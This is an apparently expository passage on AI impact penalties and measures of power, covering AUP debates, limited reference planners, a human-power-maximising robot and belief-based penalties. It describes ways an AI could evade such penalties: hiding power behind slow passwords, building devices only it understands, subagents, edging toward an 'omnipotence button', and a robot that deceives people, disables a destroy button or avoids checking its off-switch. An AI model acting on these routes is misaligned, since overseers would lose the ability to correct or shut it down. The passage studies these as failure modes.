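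Turner sided with Shah on what the series meant. Turner's theory described when people feel impacted, which happens when new observations change their expectations. He had never proposed it as a way to build an agent with little impact on people. Shah thought that if impact depends on new information, the natural baseline is what the person believed just before receiving it. But Krakovna persuaded Turner to rely less on intuitions from the series, which takes the viewpoint of someone affected by events, while designers want to know how an AI system's actions affect others.

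To illustrate the difference, she imagined riding a crowded bus where one passenger steps on her foot and another steals her wallet. Compared with before she got on, the impact on her includes both the hurt foot and the stolen wallet. To isolate the first passenger's impact, she would imagine that passenger doing nothing while the thief still took the wallet. A penalty should count only what the agent causes, so she favoured comparing its action with inaction.

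Shah proposed comparing the agent's action with what people expected it to do, instead of with doing nothing. This gives the same answer on the bus, since nobody expects a particular passenger to tread on their foot or steal from them, but a different answer on the road. Under the stepwise baseline, a driver who does nothing goes comatose at the wheel. If all the other drivers did that, there would be many crashes and a huge traffic jam, so they are constantly having an enormous impact on you just by continuing to drive. People would say that normal driving has almost no impact and that passing out at the wheel has a great deal.

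Krakovna accepted that the stepwise baseline was probably not the final answer, and suggested comparing the driver's behaviour with never having left the garage. Shah replied that the roads would then be permanently empty in the comparison, so everyone would feel the impact of not being able to drive on them at 120 miles an hour. He also didn't see when inaction should begin for a person, whose life has no obvious equivalent to the first step of a simulated agent's episode.

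| Compared with | Driving normally | Passing out and crashing |
|---|---|---|
| The driver doing nothing from now on | large impact | no impact |
| The driver never having left the garage | some impact | large impact |
| What people expected the driver to do | almost no impact | large impact |

The last row matches common sense best, but Krakovna pointed out that it also depends on imagining a world that did not happen and requires a lot of information from people. Their expectations are subjective and may not be well defined. She said that when somebody's behaviour surprises her, she often thinks she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to turn his baseline into code. He offered it as an account of what people call impactful. He had no strong view on which baseline would best prevent a catastrophe, though he thought the driving example counted against the stepwise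 one.

His baseline would also weaken as people got used to an agent. If they came to expect it to buy a steelworks every month, the next purchase would have no measured impact.

The moving car also illustrates a trade-off that Flo described in a later newsletter summary. The stepwise baseline gives an agent no reason to undo the effects of its own actions, which is why it passed the vase test in 2019. But it also ignores delayed effects, so the agent has no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion. A driver who has pulled out of the garage has set a heavy object moving and should keep steering it. The designers want the agent to counteract its earlier action on the road but not in the vase test, and neither inaction baseline distinguishes the two cases.

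A reader asked whether the baseline should be assigned a value, so that the penalty would apply to departures from a good default but not from a bad one, such as running over a pedestrian. The reply was that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what should happen, and is used to filter out events the agent did not cause. Judging whether the default is good would require the knowledge of human values that impact penalties are meant to do without.

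### Does idealised AUP say more than "be nice"?

Turner argued that none of this affected idealised AUP, which penalises changes in power in the intuitive sense. An observer could still say that an agent had gained power even if the world were secretly deterministic. Shah answered that if he were an optimal agent with perfect beliefs, he would never say that his power had changed, even intuitively, and he asked for an example of something that would change it. If Turner meant power as it looks to ordinary people, Shah thought idealised AUP was like "do what I mean", "don't do bad things" and "promote human flourishing", which would also solve the alignment problem if nobody had to define them.

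Turner gave the example of gaining a lot of money. He explained that intuitive power concerns the opportunities that someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use, so it does not matter whether the agent itself is optimal. He also said his solution had nothing to do with human values in particular. Shah said the same was true of "be nice", "follow norms" and "be obedient". Those instructions require some knowledge about humans, as does a notion of power based on what humans could notice.

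Turner valued the idealised version because it made the problem easier to think about. With it, one can ask whether the problem would be solved if designers could reliably penalise the gains in power that people perceive, and he considered that a real question with an uncertain answer. Shah did not see why one couldn't ask the same about actions that people perceive as nice. The main difference he could find was that there is more hope of formalising power than niceness without referring to humans. But such a definition would again face his original objection, since an optimal agent's power would not change from its own point of view.

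This last step is too quick, because the average over many goals does not refer to humans and can still change. That gives idealised AUP an advantage over "be nice", for which nobody in the exchange had a candidate formula. But under perfect foresight, when the average changes, it mostly falls, so it does not match well the gains Turner wanted to penalise. If an agent always knew it would win a fortune, the penalty can count the win as a gain only by comparing the agent's position with something other than the agent's own best forecast.

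In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo reached a similar view from Armstrong's examples. Flo wrote that an agent that kept its measured power low by restricting itself would still look very powerful from the outside and have as much reason as before to take power from others. Flo concluded that we need to look at power from our perspective instead of the agent's.

Turner and Shah continued their discussion in private. Turner then added a note saying he had been defending only the narrow claim that idealised AUP is correct, and that this should make people only slightly more optimistic that a working version could restrain a superintelligent agent.

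## June 2020 onward: measuring power by what a weaker planner could do

When Shah asked what power meant in the intuitive sense, Turner answered that it concerns the opportunities someone of roughly human intelligence could notice and use. He developed that answer into a definition in *Power as Easily Exploitable Opportunities*, a short talk on 28 June 2020, and posted the transcript under his forum name, TurnTrout. The new definition still averages over many goals, but it replaces the perfect planner with one of limited ability.

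### The firing squad

Turner asked his listeners to imagine a dozen soldiers about to shoot them. Under the formal definition, someone in this position probably still has a lot of power, because the definition averages what the best policy could achieve for each goal. Turner said that human brains are not secure systems, so some strange series of twitches would probably incapacitate any soldier who saw it. The best policy for almost any goal would start with those twitches and then pursue the goal.

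One reader replied only "What?" Another cited epilepsy as evidence that a sight can disable a brain, and a third found the idea plausible but hesitated to call it probable. Turner's argument also works without twitches, since there might be a sentence that would make the officer call off the execution. If even one sequence of words or movements in a trillion leads to escape, the best policy includes it, though the prisoner has no way of finding it.

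Turner did not want to conclude that feeling powerful is wholly subjective, so he looked for a sense in which the prisoner's power really is low. In the transcript, he does this by moving the stress from "could" to "I" in the question "How well could *I* achieve many goals?" The prisoner cannot think of the twitches, so they don't count towards the prisoner's power.

### Replacing the best policy

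Turner described the new definition in words, but we can also write it as a formula. Let h be the history, meaning everything the agent has observed so far. Let A be a fixed learning algorithm of roughly human ability that takes a history and a goal R and returns a policy, A(h,R). We can call A the reference planner. If V_R(h,π) is the expected discounted reward from following policy π from now on, the new measure of power is

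POWER_A(h) = average over R from D of V_R(h, A(h,R))

The old measure, without its rescaling, is

POWER(h) = average over R from D of the largest V_R(h,π) that any policy π achieves

Suppose surviving the firing squad is worth 10 to every goal and being shot is worth 0. The best policy escapes, so the old measure is 10. The reference planner pleads for mercy, which works 2% of the time, so the new measure is 0.2. If the soldiers then put down their rifles, the old measure stays at 10, while the new one rises to 10.

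The formula scores what the planner's policy would actually achieve, whatever the planner expects. If the planner wrongly believed that the soldiers were bluffing, that would affect what it tried but would not raise its score. POWER_A can never be higher than the old measure, which scores the best possible policy.

The history matters because people can do more as they learn. One reader objected that if power means having options, babies would have more power than adults, since every decision in a finite life closes off some possibilities. The new definition can avoid this result because a planner with a newborn's history knows almost nothing and would do badly at most goals, while the same planner with an adult's history knows how to read, bargain and drive.

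Turner thought the definition also made sense of power in a deterministic universe, where each person has only one possible course of action. We can still treat the person as an algorithm and ask what it would have done with a different goal.

### Why gains become visible

Turner did not write out a penalty based on this definition in the talk, but it fits easily into the 2019 formula:

R_AUP(h,a) = R(h,a) − λ · |POWER_A(h,a) − POWER_A(h,∅)| / POWER_A(h,∅)

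To compute POWER_A(h,a), a designer would suppose that the agent takes action a and the reference planner then replaces it, with the same body, possessions and history of observations. The designer would calculate how well the planner would do at each goal from there, then repeat the calculation for a no-op.

This answers part of Shah's objection to perfect planners. Under the old measure, average attainable utility can grow by at most a factor of 1/γ per step. The reference planner's average can grow much more, because the planner might never have taken that step itself. In the firing-squad example, it grows by a factor of 50, while the old limit would be about 1.11 for γ = 0.9.

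Rob Miles, who was in the audience, raised the same difficulty without the mathematics. He imagined an AI locked in a box that has thought of a good plan for getting out. If the plan will work, perhaps the AI already has the power it would seem to gain by leaving. He asked how Turner would distinguish power now from the potential for power later.

Turner said the big issue with defining power by optimal value is that an agent with consistent beliefs sees a gain in power only when something surprises it. If escape is too hard for the agent, or the agent believes it is, and someone lets it out, the agent would see itself as having much more power only afterwards.

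With a reference planner, how much the AI gains by escaping depends on whether the planner would find the escape plan. If it would, most of the value of being outside is already counted while the AI is in the box, so leaving adds little. If it would not, escaping counts as a gain even if the AI was certain from the start that it would succeed.

### What can be limited

Ben Pace, another listener, thought a lot depended on the idea of an "attainable" policy. He had no good way to define which solutions a human or an AI system could find. He said that at some level of ability, an AI might manage some "magical wireheading thing" and reach a point beyond which it could start taking more control of the world. He did not know how to measure when such policies become attainable.

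Turner replied that he was assuming an algorithm about as intelligent as a human, perhaps as measured by the Legg–Hutter metric, a formal score for how well an agent does across many environments. A designer could limit how much history the algorithm receives or how long it searches. Turner said he did not have clean answers yet. A score for general intelligence would not settle Pace's question, because two planners could have the same score while one was better at chemistry and the other at persuasion. They would find different plans, so the penalty would treat different actions as gains in power depending on which planner it used.

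A designer could limit at least four things, including the assumptions about future behaviour that Shah had suggested in the spring. In an invented example, a robot stands in front of a safe with a three-digit code, and the money inside is worth 10 to every goal. A planner with no clue to the code has time to try 50 of the 1,000 possibilities, so it averages 0.5. An optimal planner would average 10, because one of the codes is right and it would enter that one.

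| What the designer limits | Why the planner probably fails | What would count as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the world | It has never seen the code | Seeing the code |
| Search time | It has seen a riddle whose answer is the code, but it stops too soon to solve it | Finding the answer written down |
| Length of history | It saw the code a month ago, but it receives only the past week's observations | Seeing the code again |
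| Expectations about its own conduct | It knows the code but assumes it will stand idle until tomorrow, when workers will remove the safe | Getting the workers to come later |

These limits distort the measure in different ways. With a limit on search time, the measure rises if the AI writes down the answer to the riddle where the planner can read it. If the AI solves the riddle without writing anything down, the observation history and the planner's average stay the same, even though the AI can now open the safe. With a limit on history, rereading an old note looks like a gain in power. The AI could also use knowledge from observations too old for the planner to receive.

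Only the last limit leaves the planner's knowledge of the world intact, but under that limit the measured gain depends on how long the safe will stay where it is, as it did with the robot and the button.

### Power that only the AI can use

Measuring power by what a limited planner could do detects some gains in power but misses others. Suppose an AI has two ways to advance its task. It can open a bank account, which the reference planner would not have thought of doing but could easily use. Or it can build a device based on physics that only the AI understands, from materials that are available for only one day. The table gives averages over the same set of goals.

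| Action | Planner's average | AI's own average | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 60 | 0 |
| Open the bank account | 50 | 60 | λ × 40/10 = 4λ |
| Build the device | 10 | 1,000 | λ × 0/10 = 0 |

The AI's own average is the same with or without the account because it could open one the next day anyway. The penalty counts the account as a large gain because the planner could spend the money, but counts the device as no gain because the planner would not know what to do with it. If the two actions were equally useful for the task, the AI would build the device.

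Shah had this drawback in mind when he said that measuring power against "dumber" beliefs fails to use the AI system's understanding of the world. The AI can predict exactly what the device would let it do, but the formula doesn't use that prediction. This may do little harm if the AI is about as capable as the planner, because it will have few opportunities that the planner could not use. A superhuman agent might have many, and the penalty would then give it a reason to prefer those over money, staff or anything else people would recognise as power.

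The AI could also hide ordinary power from the measure. It might open the bank account but choose a password that takes an hour of computation to work out, when the planner's search stops after a minute. The planner's average would stay at 10, but the AI could still spend the money. The reference planner would then be another proxy for power that the AI had gamed.

Using a weaker planner does not rule out Armstrong's subagents either. The subagent that dismantles itself when the first agent pursues an auxiliary goal could also do so when the reference planner's policy replaces the agent's own. In all the hypothetical cases used to calculate the penalty, the subagent would disappear and the planner would do as well as if the agent had done nothing. The planner never actually takes over, so the subagent would remain free to act.

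### Choosing a stronger planner

A designer might try to close the gap by using a better reference planner. Suppose the materials for the device now remain available indefinitely, and ignore the small loss from a day's delay. The planner's average then depends on both what it can use and what it would do without help.

| Reference planner | After doing nothing | After opening the account | After building the device | What the AI is penalised for |
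|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would not open an account, could not use the device | 10 | 50 | 10 | Account |
| Would open an account, could not use the device | 50 | 50 | 50 | Nothing |
| Would open an account, could use the device but not invent it | 50 | 50 | 1,000 | Device |
| Would do everything the AI would | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Nothing |

The third planner is the most useful against the device, because many people can use machines they could never have invented. With this planner, the AI gets a penalty of λ × 950/50, or 19λ, for building the device, but none for opening the account, since the planner would have opened one itself. An opportunity counts as a gain only if the planner could use it but would not have reached it alone.

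By the last row, the planner is no weaker than the AI, and Shah's original problem returns. The planner already expects to build the device, so building it doesn't change the measured power. If some twitches would save the prisoner from the firing squad, the planner would find them, and the prisoner would again count as powerful.

A designer could add up the penalties from several planners of different strengths. This would catch both the account and the device in the example. But an invention that only the AI could use would still escape all but the strongest planners, and the strongest would probably have expected it. Choosing a planner between these extremes requires some idea of what the AI will discover.

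### Letting the agent predict itself

A commenter under TurnTrout's transcript suggested an alternative that would keep the AI's knowledge. It would replace the usual maximiser with the agent itself and measure how well the agent expects it would do at each goal if given that goal. Such an agent would understand the device completely, but would also expect the penalty to restrain its future behaviour.

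The same commenter had raised a version of this under *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the post in which Armstrong collected his counterexamples. The commenter proposed subtracting the impact penalty from every auxiliary reward as well. The penalty would then have to be consistent with itself (a fixed point). Armstrong replied that he did not understand this point at all, and the commenter did not develop it further there.

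In symbols, let W_i(a) be how much of reward i the agent expects it would earn after action a if i were its goal and the penalty still applied. The penalty would then be

Penalty(a) = average over i of |W_i(a) − W_i(∅)|

This is circular, because W_i and the penalty depend on each other. The commenter suggested avoiding this by asking only what the agent *expects* it would do, so that the agent does not have to work out its decision before making it.

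Even if this makes the definition coherent, it may not give a single answer. Suppose a button would raise the agent's total for every goal from 10 to 100, and λ = 2. An agent that expects to leave the button alone sees pressing it as a change of 90. The penalty would be 180, twice what it would gain, so it doesn't press. An agent that expects to press the button on the next turn anyway sees no change in pressing it now, so its penalty is zero and it presses. Each agent's expectation is correct, so both outcomes are consistent with the formula.

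The commenter was more interested in the steps leading to such a button, which would make the agent omnipotent. If the agent takes one step towards it for no other reason, it should expect to take the remaining steps too, so even the first step should incur a large penalty. This could improve on a reference planner that assumes the agent will idle or act at random. But the commenter saw a gap, which they called "plausible deniability". If the first step is also a step towards the agent's ordinary task, the agent might still expect the penalty to stop it from taking the remaining steps to the button.

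Suppose the agent expects a total of 10 if it does nothing and 100 if it presses the button. If a step toward the button makes it 90% sure that it will press it, its expected total becomes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 10 = 91, a change of 81. If its task lies in the same direction, the step might make it only 5% sure, so its expected total becomes 14.5, a change of 4.5. The agent could walk most of the way to the button while incurring only the smaller penalty. Pressing the button would still incur a large penalty if the agent had continued to expect not to press it, but most people would already call an agent powerful if it were standing beside a button that could make it omnipotent.

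Using the agent's own abilities may also give misleading averages. The reader who raised the point about babies imagined an AI that is superhuman at making paperclips but unsuited by design to any other goal. If it would score 1,000 for paperclips and 1 for each of 99 other goals, its average would be about 11, even if it could take over the world to make paperclips. A more general planner in the same position might score far higher, and so better show what can be achieved from there.

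### Agents without a slot for goals

The self-prediction proposal assumes that we can give an agent a different goal and see what it would do. At the talk, Daniel Filan questioned this assumption for agents in general. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning or PPO (the training method in the SafeLife tests) can reasonably be said to take a goal and a history and produce a policy. But the trained agent usually doesn't work this way. One trained to play an Atari video game may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, and changing some numbers there might make it play differently, but it has no obvious place for a user to enter a new goal.

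Turner accepted that this would be a serious worry for anyone who wanted to build the measure. The builder would have to work out an agent's learning algorithm and decide what it would mean to give that algorithm a separate goal. He argued that separating algorithm from goal is still a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, even if no person literally divides this way. He said that, at this early stage, he saw it more as a conceptual tool.

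Filan's objection is weaker against a penalty with a fixed reference planner, because the designers could choose an algorithm that accepts goals as inputs. The AI would then need only a good enough model of the world to predict what the planner's policies would achieve. The objection applies fully to the self-prediction version and to any method that measures a particular person's power by simulating that person with other goals.

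### From an explanation to a penalty

The definition fits how people judge power in the cases that led Turner to it. It explains why a prisoner facing a firing squad seems powerless and why a burglar gains power when he learns the combination to a safe. It also doesn't require anyone to specify which outcomes humans value. But it does require averaging over a distribution of goals, and which distribution to use is still disputed.

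The talk included no experiment with an agent penalised in this way and no proof that such an agent would stay weak. Turner suggested a different use, evaluating AI designs by how they respect "our power in particular". This would put the limited planner in a human's position instead of the AI's, as later work on models of limited humans does.

Despite his doubts about finding a simple formula, Turner argued in *Can we get impact measurement right?* that so many goals call for the same kinds of resources that there are many ways to measure power, and at least one is therefore more likely to work. The reference planner adds a large family of candidates, one for each choice of A and each kind of limit. This helps less if they all share a blind spot, as all planners too weak to use the AI's device do.

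A better measure of power would still need a baseline to compare each action with. On AXRP in 2021, Turner considered a tree-shaped world with no no-op, where the agent always has to move forward and every choice closes off some options. He thought a good default policy should preserve the agent's ability to pursue whatever goal its designers might later give it, but he remembered concluding that this answer was incomplete.

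One candidate default policy takes as much power as it can at each step. Turner suggested this only for small worlds where an agent can break things but cannot take over. In the grid with the crate, for example, this policy would go round the crate rather than push it into the corner. In the real world the policy would gather resources, so penalising departures from it would encourage the behaviour AUP is supposed to prevent. Filan suggested a default that keeps power at its present level, and Turner agreed that this was probably better in general.

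Turner expected both defaults to fail in a test where a conveyor belt drops sushi into a bin unless the agent intervenes. The agent has no task and should not interfere, but either default would save the sushi because that keeps more options open. An agent penalised for departing from the default would then have a reason to stop the belt. A weaker reference planner would not fix this, since even a poor planner can do more with sushi that is not in the bin.

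## 2020 to 2026: measuring power with a model of limited humans

The penalties described so far measure the agent's own abilities. In his June 2020 talk, Turner suggested judging an AI design by what happens to people's power instead. This requires a model of what people can do.

### Losing power to a better player

One difficulty is that what a person can achieve depends on what everyone else does. In 2021, Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, proposed a definition that allows for this, in a project that Turner supervised. It holds everyone else's strategy fixed and asks how well player i could do by changing only their own:

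POWER_i = average over player i's possible goals of the best expected reward i could get, given what the others do

Suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match, and the second wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, both have a power of 1, because the first already wins every round and the second could do so by switching to tails. If the first player then starts choosing at random, the second can win only half the time, so the second player's power falls to 1/2. The first player's power is still 1, because it depends only on the second player's strategy, which hasn't changed.

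Stavrianos proved that in any game where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their combined power is at least that total. The two are equal only if everyone is already playing as well as possible against the others. One commenter found this obvious, since better play limits what opponents can achieve. Turner replied that he had expected combined power to be constant and had not believed the theorem at first.

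The coin game shows why measuring the agent's own power may not be enough. If the first player were an AI, a penalty on its power would not change when it began to play better, even though its opponent would lose half their power. But the definition assumes that each player could find the best reply, which a person facing a superhuman AI probably could not.

### A robot whose only goal is human power

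Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, replace the perfect reply with a model of how people actually choose. They also replace the robot's task and penalty with a single objective, a measure of how much power the people around it have, now and in the future.

The robot neither knows nor guesses what anyone wants. Heitzig and Potham avoid learning people's goals because preferences change and nobody can infer them reliably from behaviour. The robot instead considers a wide range of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states the person might want to reach. For each goal, it estimates the probability that the person would succeed. This requires a model of how the person would act, which has four parts:

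- **Habit:** with probability ν, the person does what they usually do, which includes following social norms.
- **Limited rationality:** otherwise, they choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the chance of success they expect from it. With β = 0 they choose at random. With β = 3, they choose a button that works over one that doesn't about 95% of the time.
- **Beliefs about other people:** they have fixed expectations of what others will do, which may be wrong.
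- **Caution about the robot:** they expect the robot to take the worst action that its commitments allow.

The last assumption is deliberately unrealistic. It gives the robot a reason to make commitments, because people in the model can plan around the robot only after it rules out some of its options.

### The formulas

Let V(s,g) be the robot's estimate of the probability that a person in state s would achieve goal g. The estimate uses the person's likely behaviour and the robot's own plans, and it discounts later success. The person's power is

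X(s) = sum over all goals g of V(s,g)^ζ

W(s) = log₂ X(s)

X is roughly the number of goals the person can reliably achieve, and W expresses it in bits, so each extra bit doubles the number. The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so two certain options count for more than four that each work half the time.

In one of the paper's examples, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B. The table gives the results for a perfectly rational person and ζ = 2.

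| What the robot does | Chance of getting A, if wanted | Chance of getting B, if wanted | X | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without asking | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Offers two unlabelled buttons | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 bit |
| Offers two labelled buttons | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |

The robot therefore labels the buttons and commits itself to doing what the labels promise.

To combine the power of several people, the robot uses

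U(s) = −(sum over all people of X(s)^(−ξ))^η

With ξ = 1, this formula adds up the reciprocals of people's X values, so a person with very little power has a large effect on the total. With η = 1.1, two people who each have X = 4 give U = −0.47. If one has X = 1 and the other X = 16, their bits still add up to 4, but U is −1.07. The robot tries to maximise the discounted sum of U over time.

Heitzig and Potham chose ξ to protect a person's last bit of power. If the robot reduces someone's X from 2 to 1, the sum of reciprocals rises by 1/2. Another person with X = 2 contributes only 1/2 to the sum, so nothing the robot gives that person could make up for the loss. The protection is weaker when more people are affected. Raising three other people from X = 2 to X = 4 lowers the sum by 3/4, so the robot would take one person's last bit to do it.

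The robot also maximises "softly", which means it usually picks the best action but sometimes picks a worse one. This is meant to keep it from pushing the measure to extremes where it no longer matches what people mean by power. But such a robot will occasionally press a destructive button by mistake.

### The key and the door

The robot learns in two phases. First, it learns how a person would pursue each possible goal if the robot were as unhelpful as its commitments allow. It then keeps this model of people fixed and learns its own policy by trying actions and seeing how they affect U. Heitzig and Potham expect the first phase to converge but are less sure about the second, in which the robot's policy and people's measured power depend on each other.

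The answer may not be unique either. In one example, a person with a single goal chooses between a good action and a bad one, and the equations have three solutions for some values of β. If the person expects to choose badly later, the good action looks less valuable now, so they choose it less often, which confirms the expectation. At β ≈ 0.275, the probability of choosing the good action can be about 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72.

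Heitzig and Potham tested the method in a small grid where a locked door separates a simulated person from the square they want to reach. The robot did not know which square that was and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

This is good evidence that a robot can learn to help without knowing what a person wants. It is weak evidence about safety, because the robot couldn't gain anything by making the person worse off. The experiment included only one person, so it didn't test the formula for combining people's power. The simulated person also came from the robot's own model, so the robot never had to deal with someone it had misunderstood.

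### Raising the figure without helping

The robot gains nothing directly by changing what people want. X counts every goal on the list, whether or not anybody has it, so persuading someone to want less would leave X unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, however, a robot that can choose what two people believe about each other misleads them both. Each person has one goal and chooses whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each succeeds with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, that person succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each succeeds with probability 1/6. A person who expects the other to refuse therefore does best by cooperating. The robot convinces each that the other will refuse, so both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, the sum of reciprocals is then about 3.6, compared with 10 if both have correct beliefs and only one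 cooperates.

Here the deception produces a fairer result, and Heitzig and Potham write that this might justify it. They also suggest a penalty on the gap between what people believe about others and what those others are likely to do. That would discourage this lie but wouldn't cover false beliefs about anything else.

The robot may also gain from a mistaken view of how rational people are. Suppose it can offer a person any number of options, each of which achieves a different goal. The number that maximises X is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For ζ = 2, that is about 19 options if β = 3 and about 1,096 if β = 7. These values of β roughly match the paper's example range of human error rates, from 5% down to 0.1%. If the robot believes that β is 7, it calculates X for 1,096 options as about 274. If β is really 3, a person facing that many options would find the right one less than 2% of the time.

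Because the robot's estimate of β can differ from one state to another, it has a reason to bring about states in which people choose well. It could do this by teaching them, as Heitzig and Potham hope, but it could also favour situations in which its model overestimates how well people choose. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a version of this risk, warning that faulty training could produce a convenient but inaccurate model of people and lead to "wishful thinking".

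Even with an accurate model, X doesn't distinguish between important and trivial choices. Suppose a hospital patient can decide either whether to have an operation or which of eight colours the walls will be, but not both. If the patient chooses the colour, the robot decides about the operation. When each combination of operation and colour is a separate goal, X is 2 if the patient decides about the operation and 8 if the patient chooses the colour, so the robot would leave the patient only the choice of colour. The designers could give some goals more weight, as Heitzig and Potham consider doing in one of their examples, but the designers would then have to decide which choices matter to people, which the method is supposed to avoid.

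### What the model of people leaves out

The measure does not count the robot's own power. In another example, a robot opens a series of boxes full of switches that each control some part of the world. People can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. The robot hands those over and keeps the rest, because people couldn't use them and handing them over would delay opening the next box. It ends up controlling more of the world than the person it is helping. It would also flip its own switches if it had to do so to reach the next box.

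A limited reference planner would miss these switches too, but Heitzig and Potham's measure has the advantage of using everything the robot knows about the world to predict how people will fare. If the robot expected to use its switches against people, their measured power would fall. However, the measure relies on the robot's forecast of its own behaviour, so any power the robot expects to use well does not lower people's measured power.

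Heitzig and Potham suggest correcting this by having the robot assume a small chance at every step that it will become corrupt and start to reduce human power. The robot would then treat large reserves of power as dangerous, because its corrupted self would inherit them.

The off-switch is a harder case. In the paper's example, a robot decides whether to enable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. Suppose a person has X = 100 with the robot's help, and the robot expects a 1% chance at each step that the person will press either button if it is enabled. The robot disables both buttons only if the person's X without its help would be about 1 or less. Otherwise it enables the pause button and disables the destroy button. If it expects only a 0.1% chance that the person will press the destroy button, it enables both, but only if the person's X without it would be at least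 about 92.

The paper's calculation for a pill that causes a permanent coma gives a similar result. For a person with X = 100, the robot provides the pill only if their chance of taking it at any given step is below about one in a million. Because an irreversible option adds to a person's measured power only as long as they don't use it, the robot grants such options mainly to people it expects never to use them. That may be sensible for the pill, but people need a destroy button most when they have good reason to press it. A robot that overestimated its own usefulness would also be more likely to disable the button.

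Heitzig and Potham list manipulation and resistance to shutdown among the possible effects of their objective. They add that these effects occur only when they increase total human power, so it is unclear whether they are undesirable. This defence assumes that the measure of power is right. An error in the measure would also matter more than an error in an AUP penalty, because increasing measured power is the robot's only goal. Heitzig and Potham call independent attempts to break the whole approach the most important next step.

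### How people judge power

Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, looked for the kind of rule of thumb that Turner had suspected behind everyday talk of power. In three experiments, they asked people which of two players had more power in 30 economic games, and compared the answers with three formal models:

- **Relative expected utility:** which player can expect to end up with more resources.
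- **Relative control over resources:** which player has more control over what the other gets.
- **Relative choice:** which player has more options.

The first and third models together predicted people's judgements best, but these two measures can disagree. Suppose one player is certain to receive 10 but has no decision to make, while the other can choose between 2 and 6. The first player expects more, and the second has more choice. A formula that combined the two measures would need a weight for each.

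So the intuitive notion of power seems to have enough structure for a formula to capture part of it, which is mildly encouraging for idealised AUP. But that notion matches neither of the measures designers have proposed. Average attainable utility has no separate term for choice, and X counts a good outcome only because the person can reach it. Control over the other player's resources, which is closest to what people fear from a powerful AI, was not in the best combination. The study also covers comparisons between two players in simple games, whereas a penalty must measure how much one action changes an agent's power in a complicated world.

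### AUP with the agent's own beliefs

Two other recent works keep the AUP penalty but change its inputs. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces attainable utilities with scores from other evaluators, which may be weaker models, and adjusts λ during use. Nayebi adapts the penalty to an assistant that cannot see the whole state of the world.

Nayebi uses the assistant's own beliefs, with no deliberate limits on them. Let b be the probabilities the assistant assigns to the possible states of the world now, and b′ the probabilities it predicts for the next state after it acts and the human responds. With k auxiliary functions u_i, each of which scores a state between 0 and 1, the penalty is

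BeliefAUP = (1/k) · sum over i of |average of u_i under b − average of u_i under b′|

One auxiliary function might be whether the off-switch works. If the assistant is 95% sure that it works now and expects this to fall to 40%, the change is 0.55.

This avoids Shah's complaint about "dumber" beliefs, because the penalty uses everything the assistant knows. But it compares averages, which can hide a change. If the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the off-switch is connected, and it flips a lever that reverses whether the switch is connected, the probability is still 50%, so the penalty is zero. If the assistant had first checked and found the switch connected, the penalty for this function would have been 1, so an assistant that could choose whether to check would have a reason not to.

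Nayebi's main theorem concerns a one-round game in which the assistant can act immediately, wait for a human's approval or shut itself down. The assistant's five objectives, in order of priority, are to defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and do its task. If these objectives are weighted as the theorem requires, every optimal policy waits for approval and tells the truth. Nayebi also concludes that the impact penalty will be zero, but assumes in the proof that the assistant can always send a truthful message that makes the penalty zero.

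The proofs work for any choice of auxiliary functions, including ones that have nothing to do with power. This makes the theorem more general, but it also means the theorem can't show that the penalty tracks power. Most of the protection comes from the top-ranked score, which rewards the assistant for waiting.

Nayebi extends the result to several rounds and to imperfectly learned scores, and puts an upper limit on the probability that the assistant acts without approval, lies or has an impact that the penalty detects. The theorem assumes that any subagent inherits the same five scores, so it does not cover Armstrong's unrestricted subagents. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break the rules.

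The guarantee for several rounds also requires the assistant to discount future rewards heavily. Increasing the weights can satisfy the condition for waiting only if γ is below 1/2, and the condition for low impact may require γ below 1/3. For higher values of γ, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards, which limits how large they can get. Clipping the rewards to the same range in every round would not be enough, because it would limit the benefit of waiting now as well as the possible gains later.

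Even with a low γ, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.3 and ten rounds, one factor in the upper limit is about 73,000, so the errors in the learned scores would have to be tiny compared with the safety margins. An assistant with γ = 0.3 values a reward ten steps away at about six millionths of an immediate one, so it would have little reason to plan a slow takeover anyway.

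## 2021 to 2026: does the argument apply to agents produced by training?

Nearly every argument about AUP has assumed that the agent works out which action has the highest penalised reward and takes it. The planning agents in the 2019 grids worked this way, but most modern AI systems do not. Developers train a neural network by reinforcing some of its behaviour, and the trained network may not choose its actions to get reward at all. Turner came to think he had missed this distinction even while doing a doctorate on reinforcement learning. He published an essay about the mistake in 2022, and several of his posts on AUP now open with a warning that they wrongly treat reward functions as specifying goals.

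### How reward shapes behaviour

Turner gives the example of a person who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as looking forward to the company or noticing that the shop is close. Few of those thoughts are about reward, so the person mostly comes to like pizza and friends. Similarly, if a developer presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the robot's habits of spotting rubbish and carrying it there. The robot might later learn what the button does and still have no motivation to press it, because pressing it wouldn't put any rubbish away.

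Turner argued that selecting agents for getting a lot of reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly want other things. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for wanting red objects as for wanting reward. Some learning algorithms provably find the best policy eventually, but the proofs assume far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

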